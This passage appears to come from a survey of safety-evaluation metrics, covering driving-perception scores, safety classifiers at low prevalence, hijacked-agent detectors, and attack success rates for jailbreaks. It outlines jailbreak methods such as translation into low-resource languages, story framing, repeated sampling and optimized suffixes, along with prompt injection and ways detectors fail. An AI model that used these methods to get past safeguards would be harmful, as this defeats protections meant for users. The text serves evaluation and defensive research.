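A research group at the University of Tübingen also includes the severity of a possible collision in its scores. The first of these appears in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented at a conference in 2020). If a detector misses an object and the resulting collision would probably be fatal, the score drops to zero. In one street scene, a detector found five of nine objects with no false alarms, which gave it 100% precision, but its safety score was zero because it missed a cyclist on a collision course.

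This score can also change which detector ranks higher. On a simulated motorway, YOLOv3 had a higher mAP than RRC (0.21 versus 0.04), but RRC had a higher safety score (0.19 versus 0.14). Volk and colleagues conclude that RRC found fewer cars overall but more of those that could cause a collision. Both safety scores still fall in the lowest of the five categories, which indicates a high risk of fatality.

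In December 2025, the group published a new score in *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025). They say the older score's method for deciding which objects are relevant does not work optimally in critical situations. The new score multiplies each missed object's criticality by the severity of a possible collision. It estimates severity with statistical models of real accidents, which account for impact speed and, for pedestrians, age.

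The object safety score gives the worst miss a weight of 16, the second worst a weight of 4, and each remaining object a weight of 1. Suppose a detector misses one of ten equally critical objects, and the collision would have the maximum severity. Its recall is 90%, but its object safety score is 1 − 16/28, or 0.43.

In one test scenario, a car approaches an intersection and its detector misses another car coming from the left. Over 28 frames, the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the two cars get closer, while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Gamerdinger and colleagues used simulated detectors in scenarios that end in an accident, so the experiment shows that the score responds to a dangerous miss as intended but does not test whether cars with higher scores crash less often.

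### When the model of harm is wrong

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) measures harm by the effort needed to avoid a collision. This is how hard the car would have to brake for a missed object, or how much speed it would lose by braking unnecessarily for a false alarm. Between 65% and 93% of the errors in the study were below its thresholds for a critical error.

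Many of the errors above the thresholds were probably harmless too. About 90% of the missed cars that the braking measure rated as critical on nuScenes were not in the vehicle's path, and the median one was more than 20 m to the side. The model has no information about lanes, so a car on the other side of the road can count as a threat.

The result depends heavily on the model's test for whether a collision is possible. Kaul and colleagues compared two tests. The first counts a collision as possible if the vehicles could meet by accelerating, braking or swerving within normal limits, and it classed 2,946 of the missed objects (98%) as critical. The second follows a single predicted path for each vehicle and classed only 47 (2%) as critical. The second test is stricter but not necessarily more accurate, because it can overlook a collision that would happen if one of the drivers changed course.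 Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to find errors worth reviewing, but not to certify that a system is safe.

*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces a data set that labels each object by how critical it is to perceive, based partly on how the object moves.

### Human judgments of rare driving scenes

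People can also judge harm directly. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three planners, the programs that choose a car's path, on 151 rare and difficult driving scenes. The usual score, average displacement error, is the average distance between the planned path and an expert driver's path. Annotators instead judged whether the planned path posed a threat that the expert's path did not. AI agents then classified the threats, and people reviewed the unclear cases.

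| Planner | Average displacement error over 5 seconds (lower is better) | Paths with an added threat |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 | 65% |
| VMA | 2.46 | 53% |
| RAP | 2.62 | 51% |

The two measures rank the planners in opposite orders. Displacement error ignores direction, so a small deviation toward another vehicle can score better than a large but safe detour. VMA and RAP differ by only about three scenes, but Poutine added a threat in at least 18 more scenes than either.

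The benchmark's existing human ratings did not solve the problem. In the highest rating group, 40% of paths still had an added threat. In one scene, a path got a perfect rating even though the car, unlike the expert, failed to yield to a cyclist.

Annotators were instructed to include possible future risks, so the 65% is not a crash rate. The labels also depend on the annotators' training. Three researchers from the project agreed on 79% of scenes, while two annotators from outside it were less consistent. Two of the three researchers had also been inconsistent until Sun and colleagues added more examples to the instructions.

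## Safety classifiers scored on average and used on rare cases

A safety classifier gives each case a confidence score. A company that uses one to screen chatbot prompts picks a single threshold and blocks every prompt that scores above it. Evaluators, however, often report a metric averaged over all possible thresholds, using test sets where harmful prompts are far more common than in real use. Both choices can make a classifier look much better than it would be in practice, and they can also rank a worse classifier above a better one.

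### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how many false alarms a detector raises at each level of recall. To draw it, the evaluator starts with a threshold so high that the detector flags nothing, then lowers it step by step, plotting recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. The curve starts at 0% on both axes and ends at 100% on both, where the detector flags everything.

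The area under this curve, or AUROC, is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.5 for one that guesses. It equals the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. It is also the average recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. Rates below 1% therefore get 1% of the weight, so a detector that catches no harmful prompts in that range loses at most 0.01 of AUROC.

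Suppose detector A finds no harmful prompts until its false positive rate reaches 1%, and all of them from there on, so its AUROC is 0.99. Detector B finds 90% of harmful prompts with no false positives but scores the other 10% below every harmless prompt, so its AUROC is 0.90. A company that can accept a false positive rate of at most 0.5% would catch no harmful prompts with detector A and 90% of them with detector B.

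Most of the false positive rates that AUROC covers are too high for a filter that blocks requests. At a rate of 50%, a chatbot would refuse half the harmless requests it received. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Apple, notes that real deployments often need rates below 1%. Anthropic runs classifiers that screen its models' conversations for dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first version raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the newer version refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

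### Why most alarms can be wrong

Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on how common harmful prompts are, but precision does. Let π be the prevalence, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Out of N prompts, the detector correctly flags πRN harmful ones and wrongly flags (1 − π)FN harmless ones, so:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a detector has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and one prompt in a thousand is harmful. Out of a million prompts, 1,000 are harmful and the detector flags 800 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 800 of the 10,790 alarms are correct, or about 7%. The same detector looks very different at other prevalences:

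| Prevalence | Precision | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.8% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 89.9% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 44.7% | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 7.4% | 12.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 125 |

When harmful cases are this rare, reducing false alarms improves precision far more than catching more harmful cases. At 0.1% prevalence and a 1% false positive rate, raising recall from 80% to 100% increases precision only from 7.4% to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% while keeping recall at 80% increases precision to 44.5%.

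Low precision can be acceptable if an alarm only sends the prompt to a slower, more accurate classifier. Suppose the first stage flags 95% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones, and the second confirms 90% of the flagged harmful prompts and 1% of the flagged harmless ones. Together they have 85.5% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, which gives 46% precision when 0.1% of prompts are harmful. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) reports that probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, work well as a first stage. A suitable false positive rate might therefore be 10% for a first stage and 0.1% for a filter that blocks users directly.

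### RARE25, a cancer challenge with realistic prevalence

Medical screening has the same problem, and the 2025 RARE25 challenge measured it. People with Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the lower esophagus, have regular camera examinations because the condition can lead to cancer. Fewer than 1% of those without precancerous changes develop cancer each year, so nearly all the images are normal. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano et al., 2026) reports on 11 teams whose programs had to recognize neoplasia, which here means early cancerous or precancerous growths.

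The training set had 2,937 normal images and 158 with neoplasia. The hidden test set had 23,176 normal images and 3,232 with neoplasia, so 12% of its images showed neoplasia, far more than in routine examinations. To correct for this, Jaspers and colleagues built 1,000 resampled test sets. Each contained all the normal images and one neoplasia image for every 100 normal ones.

The main score was precision at 90% recall. The organizers set each program's threshold so that it found 90% of the neoplasia images, then measured how many of its alarms were correct. They also computed AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), the same kind of area as average precision in object detection. The table shows which teams came first most often in the resampled test sets, with the share of sets that each team won:

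| Metric | Most wins | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 90% recall | IMSY, 60.0% | UT, 30.0% | Jmees-inc, 6.9% |
| AUROC | IMSY, 60.4% | UT, 33.5% | Jmees-inc, 3.1% |
| AUPRC | UT, 58.0% | MEDAI, 40.2% | agaldran, 1.4% |

In RARE25, the same three teams ranked in the same order on AUROC and on precision at 90% recall, but the difference between the top two looked negligible on AUROC. IMSY led UT by 0.3% on AUROC and by 17% on precision.

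AUROC is also a poor guide to how many alarms are false. IMSY's AUROC on the full test set was 0.920. At the realistic ratio, its median precision at 90% recall was 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for each correct one, and no team's precision reached 4%.

On the full test set, IMSY's precision at 90% recall was 32%, which at that set's prevalence implies that the program flagged about 27% of the normal images. With the same false positive rate and 100 normal images for each neoplasia image, precision would be 3.3%, close to the 3.5% that Jaspers and colleagues measured. The change in prevalence therefore explains nearly all of the difference between 32% and 3.5%.

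The winner by median AUPRC did change, from IMSY on the full test set (0.822) to UT at the realistic ratio (0.532). AUPRC depends on prevalence, but it still averages over thresholds. UT's average precision of about 53% must come mostly from strict thresholds that miss many cases, since its precision at 90% recall was only about 3%. A doctor who needs to find nearly every early cancer would not use those thresholds.

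Accuracy was the least informative score. One team, SAINTS, reported 97.25% accuracy on its own validation images, about 95% of which were normal, but its precision at 90% recall on those images was 8.9%.

### Reasoning that raises accuracy and lowers recall

In the Apple study, Chegini and colleagues tested whether classifiers work better when they write out their reasoning before answering. One task was to decide whether a prompt or a chatbot's response was unsafe. The other was to detect hallucinations, which are answers that the supplied documents don't support. The researchers based each score on the probability the classifier gave to the word "Unsafe" rather than "Safe", or on the matching pair of words for hallucinations.

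For the safety task, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open language model, and tested it on nine data sets. The averages were:

| Metric | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at 5% false positives | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at 3% false positives | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at 0.1% false positives | 3.7% | 19.8% |

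A developer who compared accuracy would turn reasoning on, but at a 1% false positive rate the filter would then catch about a third as many unsafe cases as it would without reasoning. Accuracy was measured at the default threshold, a probability of 0.5. At that threshold, the classifier with reasoning flagged 15.3% of safe cases, far too many for a filter that blocks users.

The mode with the higher AUROC was the right choice here, but not on the hallucination task. Lynx-8B, a model fine-tuned to detect hallucinations, had a higher AUROC with reasoning than without it (0.876 vs. 0.843), but lower recall at a 1% false positive rate (35.4% vs. 46.5%). At a 15% false positive rate, recall was higher with reasoning (77.9% vs. 71.6%). The two ROC curves cross, and AUROC gives most of its weight to the higher false positive rates, where reasoning improves recall.

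Chegini and colleagues also ran the safety test on eight models without fine-tuning. Reasoning lowered average recall at 1% false positives in all eight, by between 2 and 24 percentage points, but raised accuracy in six. These were open models from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

### Errors made with near certainty

Recall at a 1% false positive rate depends on the highest-scoring safe prompts. With 1,000 safe prompts, at most ten can score above the threshold. If 50 of them score above 0.99, the threshold must also be above 0.99, and an unsafe prompt with a score of 0.95 isn't flagged. At the default threshold of 0.5, those 50 errors count the same as 50 errors with scores of 0.6.

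Chegini and colleagues found that when the fine-tuned model reasoned, most of its scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when its answer was wrong. When it didn't reason, more of its scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and its wrong answers tended to be less confident.

They also stopped models partway through their reasoning to see how the score changed. In one example, the model gave a safe prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% at the end. On average, the scores of false positives rose steadily as the reasoning continued. Some of that rise is inevitable because only prompts that end above 50% count as false positives, so the comparison of scores with and without reasoning is stronger evidence.

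Reasoning can remove many of a classifier's errors while making the remaining ones harder to filter out. Without reasoning, an untuned Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe cases. Reasoning corrected 705 of these but added 63 new false alarms. This greatly improves results at the default threshold, but performance at a strict threshold depends on the model's confidence in the remaining false alarms.

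Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 did not solve the problem. Chegini and colleagues tested this with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. At 1% false positives, average recall using the stated numbers was 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without. Using word probabilities with the same prompts, it was 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without. Stated confidence takes only a few distinct values, so many prompts tie. If 5% of safe prompts get the highest score given to any prompt, no threshold can flag just 1% of them.

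The most effective remedy was an ensemble that averages the scores from the two modes with equal weight. On CovidQA, one of the hallucination data sets, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the ensemble. CovidQA is an exception to the general pattern, since reasoning helped there even at a strict threshold. The model made very few false alarms on this data set to begin with.

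Chegini and colleagues say that the ensemble consistently matches or beats the better mode, but their safety results are more mixed. At a 1% false positive rate, the ensemble's recall was slightly higher than recall without reasoning for three of the five standard models and lower for two. For Qwen-32B, the ensemble's recall was 33.0%, compared with 36.1% without reasoning and 24.1% with it. The ensemble results cover only untuned models, so they don't show whether the ensemble would close the large gap in the fine-tuned classifier. The ensemble also requires running the classifier in both modes.

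Another option is to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least 90% certain. This raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on one data set, ToxicChat, but answering without reasoning generally remained better.

### Detectors of hijacked agents

An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked or otherwise abnormal runs. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

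Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent runs. They set each detector's threshold to catch 80% of attacks in the training data, and calculated precision assuming that 2% of runs are attacks. The weighted AUPRC in the last column is also calculated at that 2% rate.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Weighted AUPRC |
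|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior only | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 0.152 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 76.9% | 17.3% | 8.3% | 0.089 |
| Behavior and tools used | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 0.232 |
| Behavior and sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 0.382 |

The detector that reads behavior and tools would have about 80% precision on the test set, where half of the runs are attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 7.6%, or 12 false alarms for each correct alarm, and at 0.1% it would be 0.4%.

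The ranking of the first two rows depends on the metric. AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, scores higher than the behavior-only detector on AUROC but lower on weighted AUPRC, by more than the sampling error. Its AUPRC is lower because the behavior-only detector is better at strict thresholds that catch only a few attacks, and AUPRC gives those thresholds a lot of weight. At the thresholds in the table, AlignmentCheck has higher precision. On these data, it is still the better choice for a security team that wants to catch most attacks.

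Two detectors with nearly the same AUROC can also differ widely in precision. On AgentDojo, a second collection of agent runs, AlignmentCheck's AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Under the tool's own rule for flagging a run, precision at a 2% attack rate was 9.6% with Llama and 32.0% with Claude. Recall was similar, at 90.0% with Llama and 88.3% with Claude, but Llama flagged 17.3% of harmless runs and Claude only 3.8%. On AgentDrift, precision was higher with Llama (7.3%) than with Claude (5.4%).

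The false positive rate is also an average, and it depends on which harmless cases the test includes. The detector that reads behavior and tools flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of hard negatives (harmless runs that resemble attacks). At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. The 7.6% precision in the table comes from a test set in which 27% of the harmless runs were hard negatives. Reporting only the overall false positive rate hides this difference, just as pooled recall hides low recall on one class.

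A strong result at a realistic prevalence can still be misleading. A simple text classifier had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift and raised no false alarms on 825 harmless runs. That is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.4%. Abbasi and colleagues found that the classifier had mainly learned the wording of the templates behind the synthetic data.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared prompt injection detectors in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*. No detector was best in every setting, and a good ranking score did not guarantee good results at low false positive rates.

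### AUROC on a logarithmic scale

One way to give low false positive rates more weight is to put them on a logarithmic scale. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, use this version to evaluate probes that detect requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. They include only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%:

log-scaled AUROC = ½ × the area under recall plotted against log₁₀(F), from F = 0.001 to F = 0.1

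Dividing by two, because the range spans two powers of ten, keeps the score between 0 and 1. False positive rates from 0.1% to 1% get half of the weight, and those from 1% to 10% get the other half. In ordinary AUROC, these ranges get 0.9% and 9% of the weight. A detector that guesses at random scores about 0.02 instead of 0.5, so scores from the two kinds of AUROC can't be compared.

Ordinary AUROC can leave little room for improvement, as He and colleagues' results show. On biological requests, the strongest existing probe of the same type already had an AUROC of 97.4%, and theirs reached 98.2%. Over the same baseline, they report a 35.55% increase in recall at 1% false positives and a 16.80% increase in log-scaled AUROC.

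The two kinds of AUROC can also rank probes differently. On six data sets of more general high-stakes conversations, with Llama 3.1 as the underlying model, the new probe had the highest average AUROC, 95.7%, but its average log-scaled AUROC was 66.5%, lower than the 69.7% for a probe that learns which words to attend to. That probe needs the whole conversation, while the new one can raise an alarm as the model writes.

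The choice of harmless examples also affects log-scaled AUROC. One older probe scored 93.4% when He and colleagues drew the harmless examples from general chatbot conversations, but 19.6% when they drew them only from conversations about biology. The new probe scored 96.0% and 68.3%, respectively.

Log-scaled AUROC is more stable than recall at a single false positive rate because it draws on many thresholds, but it is still an average. Suppose one detector has 20% recall at false positive rates from 0.1% to 1% and 90% recall from 1% to 10%, while another has 55% recall throughout. Both have a log-scaled AUROC of 0.55, but at a false positive rate of 0.5%, the second finds nearly three times as many harmful prompts.

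Log-scaled AUROC also depends on the range of false positive rates chosen, and the range He and colleagues used doesn't go low enough to cover the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. That system's 0.05% refusal rate includes correct refusals, so its false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. Log-scaled AUROC is useful for comparing detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold, but after that, recall at the intended false positive rate is more relevant.

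### Noise at very low false positive rates

Recall at a very low false positive rate can be too noisy to compare detectors, because it depends on a handful of harmless cases. With 1,000 harmless prompts, a 1% rate allows ten false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%. A 0.1% rate allows only one, and the true rate could be between almost zero and 0.6%. He and colleagues cite this noise as a reason to prefer log-scaled AUROC.

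Some reversals may just be noise. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to recognize spam emails and tested them on text messages. When they had at most ten examples of spam, adding many harmless training examples raised AUROC by 0.012 on average but lowered recall at 1% false positives by 0.031. Differences this small give little reason to choose one training method over the other.

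Harmless examples are usually easy to collect, since most real traffic is harmless. With 10,000 of them, a measured false positive rate of 1% corresponds to a true rate of about 0.8% to 1.2%. Measuring a rate of 0.1% with the same relative precision takes about 100,000 examples.

Harmful examples are harder to find, and having few of them limits how precisely anyone can measure recall. With 100 harmful prompts, a recall of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The teams in RARE25 had the same problem. Five-fold cross-validation on 158 neoplasia images leaves about 32 in each fold, so the threshold for 90% recall depends on the three or four images with the lowest scores. Team agaldran found that its results varied substantially from fold to fold.

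Evaluators can get more precise estimates by keeping all their harmful examples and weighting the data to match a low prevalence. In an earlier version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues instead discarded attacks until they made up only 2% of the runs. For one detector, this made the confidence interval for AUPRC about 2.5 times as wide as weighting did. Even with weighting, small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty. AgentDojo had only 392 harmless runs, and the 32.0% precision with Claude has an interval from 20.3% to 59.1%.

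The main result of the Apple study is probably not due to noise. Chegini and colleagues give no confidence intervals for recall, but the fine-tuned classifier had higher recall without reasoning on all nine safety data sets at a 1% false positive rate. If the two modes were equally good and the data sets independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 512. Results from the eight untuned models also favor classifying without reasoning.

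A precise measurement can still overstate how well a classifier will work in real use. Chegini and colleagues set a separate threshold for each data set, using the same cases on which they measured recall. A deployed filter needs a threshold in advance, and its false positive rate can change with the traffic. Abbasi and colleagues found that the detector that reads behavior and tools had a false positive rate of between 12% and 32%, depending on the area of work, when its training data included that area. When the training data left the area out, the rate rose to between 50% and 72%.

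## Attack and violation rates averaged over prompts and steps

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of adversarial attempts that produce the forbidden behavior, such as a chatbot giving instructions for a weapon. A violation rate is the share of responses, steps or runs in which a system breaks a rule, whether or not anyone attacked it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies violation rates as process metrics, which track what an agent does during a task, while outcome metrics record how the task ended. Both rates average yes-or-no judgments, so one kind of failure can raise either rate by at most the share of attempts, responses, steps or runs in which it occurs.

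### What goes into the rate

An evaluator who reports an ASR has chosen the prompts, the number of attempts at each one, the judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded, and the way to average the results. Despite the name, the unit is often the request rather than the attempt:

ASR = requests with at least one successful attempt / all requests

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For p = 1%, that chance is 1% with one attempt and about 60% with 90. Counting a request as broken after a single success therefore gives rare failures far more weight than averaging over attempts does. But it also hides how rare they are, because with 392 attempts, a request on which 1% of attempts succeed counts almost the same as one on which every attempt succeeds.

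In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on Llama 2-7B, a small open model. They sent it 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safety training). With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100 responses per request, 50% of the requests succeeded at least once as judged by a language model that looked for specific, convincing help, and 42% did in an informal manual check.

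The choice of denominator can also change which model looks safer. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) defines ASR as harmful responses divided by all prompts, and the harmful content rate as harmful responses divided by the prompts that the model did not refuse. Suppose model X refuses 90 of 100 prompts and gives 8 harmful answers, while model Y refuses 50 and gives 10. X has a lower ASR than Y (8% vs. 10%) but a higher harmful content rate (80% vs. 20%). *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which tests agents, reports ASR both over all cases and over only the cases in which the agent completed its original task.

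### Two systems that change places

Suppose a red-team test has 900 prompts about common hazards and 100 about a rare one:

| System | Failures on common hazards | Failures on the rare hazard | Pooled rate | Per-group rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 900 (1%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 3.9% | 15.5% |
| B | 45 of 900 (5%) | 2 of 100 (2%) | 4.7% | 3.5% |

System A does better on the pooled rate and system B does better on the per-group rate. A is 4 points better on common hazards and B is 28 points better on the rare one, so A leads on the pooled rate only when common hazards make up more than 28/32, or 87.5%, of the prompts. Here they make up 90%. If 130 of the 1,000 prompts covered the rare hazard instead of 100, B would do better on both rates.

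If the prompts are a random sample of real use, the pooled rate estimates how often the system will fail. The per-group rate doesn't estimate this, because it corresponds to an imaginary user who asks about the rare hazard half the time.

Testers write red-team prompts to provoke failures and decide how many to write for each hazard, so the prompts are not a random sample. Requests from real traffic don't show the overall failure rate either if evaluators pick out the hard ones. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra gave safer answers than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests, some taken from real traffic and others written by human red-teamers. That result compares the two models on difficult requests, which may make up a very different share of ordinary use.

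Suppose that in real use only one prompt in 1,000 concerns the rare hazard. Out of a million prompts, system A would fail on about 10,290 and system B on about 49,970. A would have about a fifth as many failures as B, which makes the case for A much stronger than the test suggested. But A would fail on 300 of the 1,000 rare-hazard prompts, and B on only 20. Choosing between them requires judging how severe each kind of failure is, which neither average measures.

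### Violations per step and per run

The choice between steps and runs is the closest match to the choice between voxels and lesions. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs of 200 steps each, and 20 of the runs contain one violation. The violation rate is 20 out of 20,000 steps, or 0.1%, but 20 out of 100 runs, or 20%. The first agent in the table has these results, and the other two also make 100 runs of 200 steps:

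| Agent | Violations | Runs with a violation | Rate per step | Rate per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 20 | 0.1% | 20% |
| Second | 20 | 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Third | 40 | 5 | 0.2% | 5% |

The first two agents have the same violation rate per step, but a user of the first is 20 times as likely to have a run with a violation. The first agent has a lower rate than the third per step but a higher rate per run. The rate per run doesn't account for the number of violations in each run, so a run with one violation counts the same as a run with 20.

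In one respect, a per-step rate hides small failures even more than Dice does, because it divides by all steps, including the harmless ones. Dice leaves correctly unmarked healthy tissue out of its formula, so a larger scan doesn't raise the score. If the first agent took 400 steps to do the same work and still committed 20 violations, its per-step rate would halve to 0.05%, while its per-run rate would stay at 20%. Voxel accuracy has a similar problem and is close to 100% for almost any scan with small lesions.

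The risk to users from a given per-step violation rate also depends on run length. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of a violation, 18% of 200-step runs contain at least one, as do 86% of 2,000-step runs. A per-step rate from short tests can therefore look reassuring even when the agent will violate a rule in most of its longer runs.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a survival rate in a clinical trial estimates the rate for a wider group of patients. They consider a comparison of two ASRs meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR accurately measures its own probability (measurement validity).

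Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example of incoherence from a 2023 study of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. Generation exploitation, which varies the settings that control how a model picks its words, had an ASR of 89%. GCG, which adds an optimized string of characters to the prompt, had an ASR of 31%. But generation exploitation was scored on 392 responses to each request and counted as successful if any one of them succeeded, while GCG was scored on a single response. They compare this to judging one treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

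They then collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts at each of 49 settings. The average success rate of a single response stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many prompts and raised it slightly above zero for others, and these changes roughly canceled out in the average.

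Attacks with the same 20% success rate per response can have very different success rates over 49 attempts. At one extreme, 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and the others never do, so the rate over 49 attempts is also 20%. If all 100 prompts instead succeed a fifth of the time, almost all of them will succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

Repeated attempts may also explain much of the success of elaborate jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study that used the same prompts and about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model. The judges differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

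Those 160 prompts also have a validity problem. Each was supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI providers, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy. Only one would clearly lead to a violation if the model complied, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high ASR in that category is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

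The judge is a further source of error. Let α be the true attack success probability for single responses, TPR the judge's recall and FPR its false positive rate. The expected result is:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose two systems both have a true attack success rate α of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first system's responses, the judge has a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 16%, so the expected ASR is 46%. On the second system's, it has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, so the expected ASR is 60%, and the systems seem to differ by 14 points although they are equally safe. When failures are rare, the judge's false alarms can outnumber the real failures it catches, as a safety classifier's do at low prevalence. With an α of 1%, a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, the expected ASR is 2.9%, nearly three times the true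 rate.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models and found that the choice of judge could move an attack from first place to last. One attack translates harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its average attack success rate was 96.0% when they counted every response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when a language model judged whether the response gave specific, convincing help. Of the 50 final responses they reviewed from one of the models, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

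The number of attempts also changed which attack ranked higher. On the same model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for one that wraps the request in a science-fiction story. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both attacks to five responses per request, the story attack had a 66% success rate and the rewriting attack 16%. They also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole change.

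Agreement between a judge and human labels is also an aggregate metric. In the pilot for *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, a language model judge matched the author's labels in 66.7% to 98.1% of 54 cases, depending on the type of label, but it matched none of the labels on the few responses that the author had marked as a safety risk. The pilot is small and has only one human labeler, but it shows why agreement should be reported separately for the failures a judge is supposed to catch.

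### How public benchmarks and system cards combine results

AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 hazards. Its official English test has 12,000 private prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. The overall grade is based on the share of all responses that violate the benchmark's standard. Because each hazard has the same number of prompts, this share equals the average of the 12 hazards' violation rates, with each hazard weighted one twelfth.

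That design keeps rare hazards from being outnumbered, but a failure concentrated in one hazard still has limited influence on the overall rate. Suppose a system gives violating responses to 2% of the prompts in 11 hazards and 40% of the prompts in the twelfth, weapons of mass destruction. Its overall rate is 5.2%. AILuminate grades systems against a reference built from two small open models, and a system with less than half as many violations as the reference gets "Very Good". If the reference had an overall rate of 12%, this system would get that grade.

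The separate hazard grades would reveal the problem, although the thresholds are lenient where the reference models do badly. A system can give violating responses to 36.6% of weapons prompts, or 16.7% of hate prompts, and still be graded "Good" for that hazard on the scale MLCommons published with its GPT-4o mini results. When the automatic judge errs, it tends to mark safe responses as unsafe, so the true rates are probably lower.

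In its draft jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons reports a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a system's ordinary safety and its safety under attack. This subtracts out failures that happen without an attack. A system whose violation rate rises from 1% to 15% under attack has a gap of 14 points, while one that rises from 40% to 45% has a gap of only 5.

The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) runs a public test that uses the classifier Llama Guard 4 as its judge. The headline score is the fraction of all responses that Llama Guard 4 classifies as safe, so categories with more prompts affect it more. QCRI also calculates a separate score for each category.

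System cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model, often contain similar averages. *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives an overall harmless response rate of 97.84% on single harmful requests. That is only 1.4 percentage points lower than the rate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, but the share of undesirable responses nearly tripled, from about 0.8% to 2.2%.

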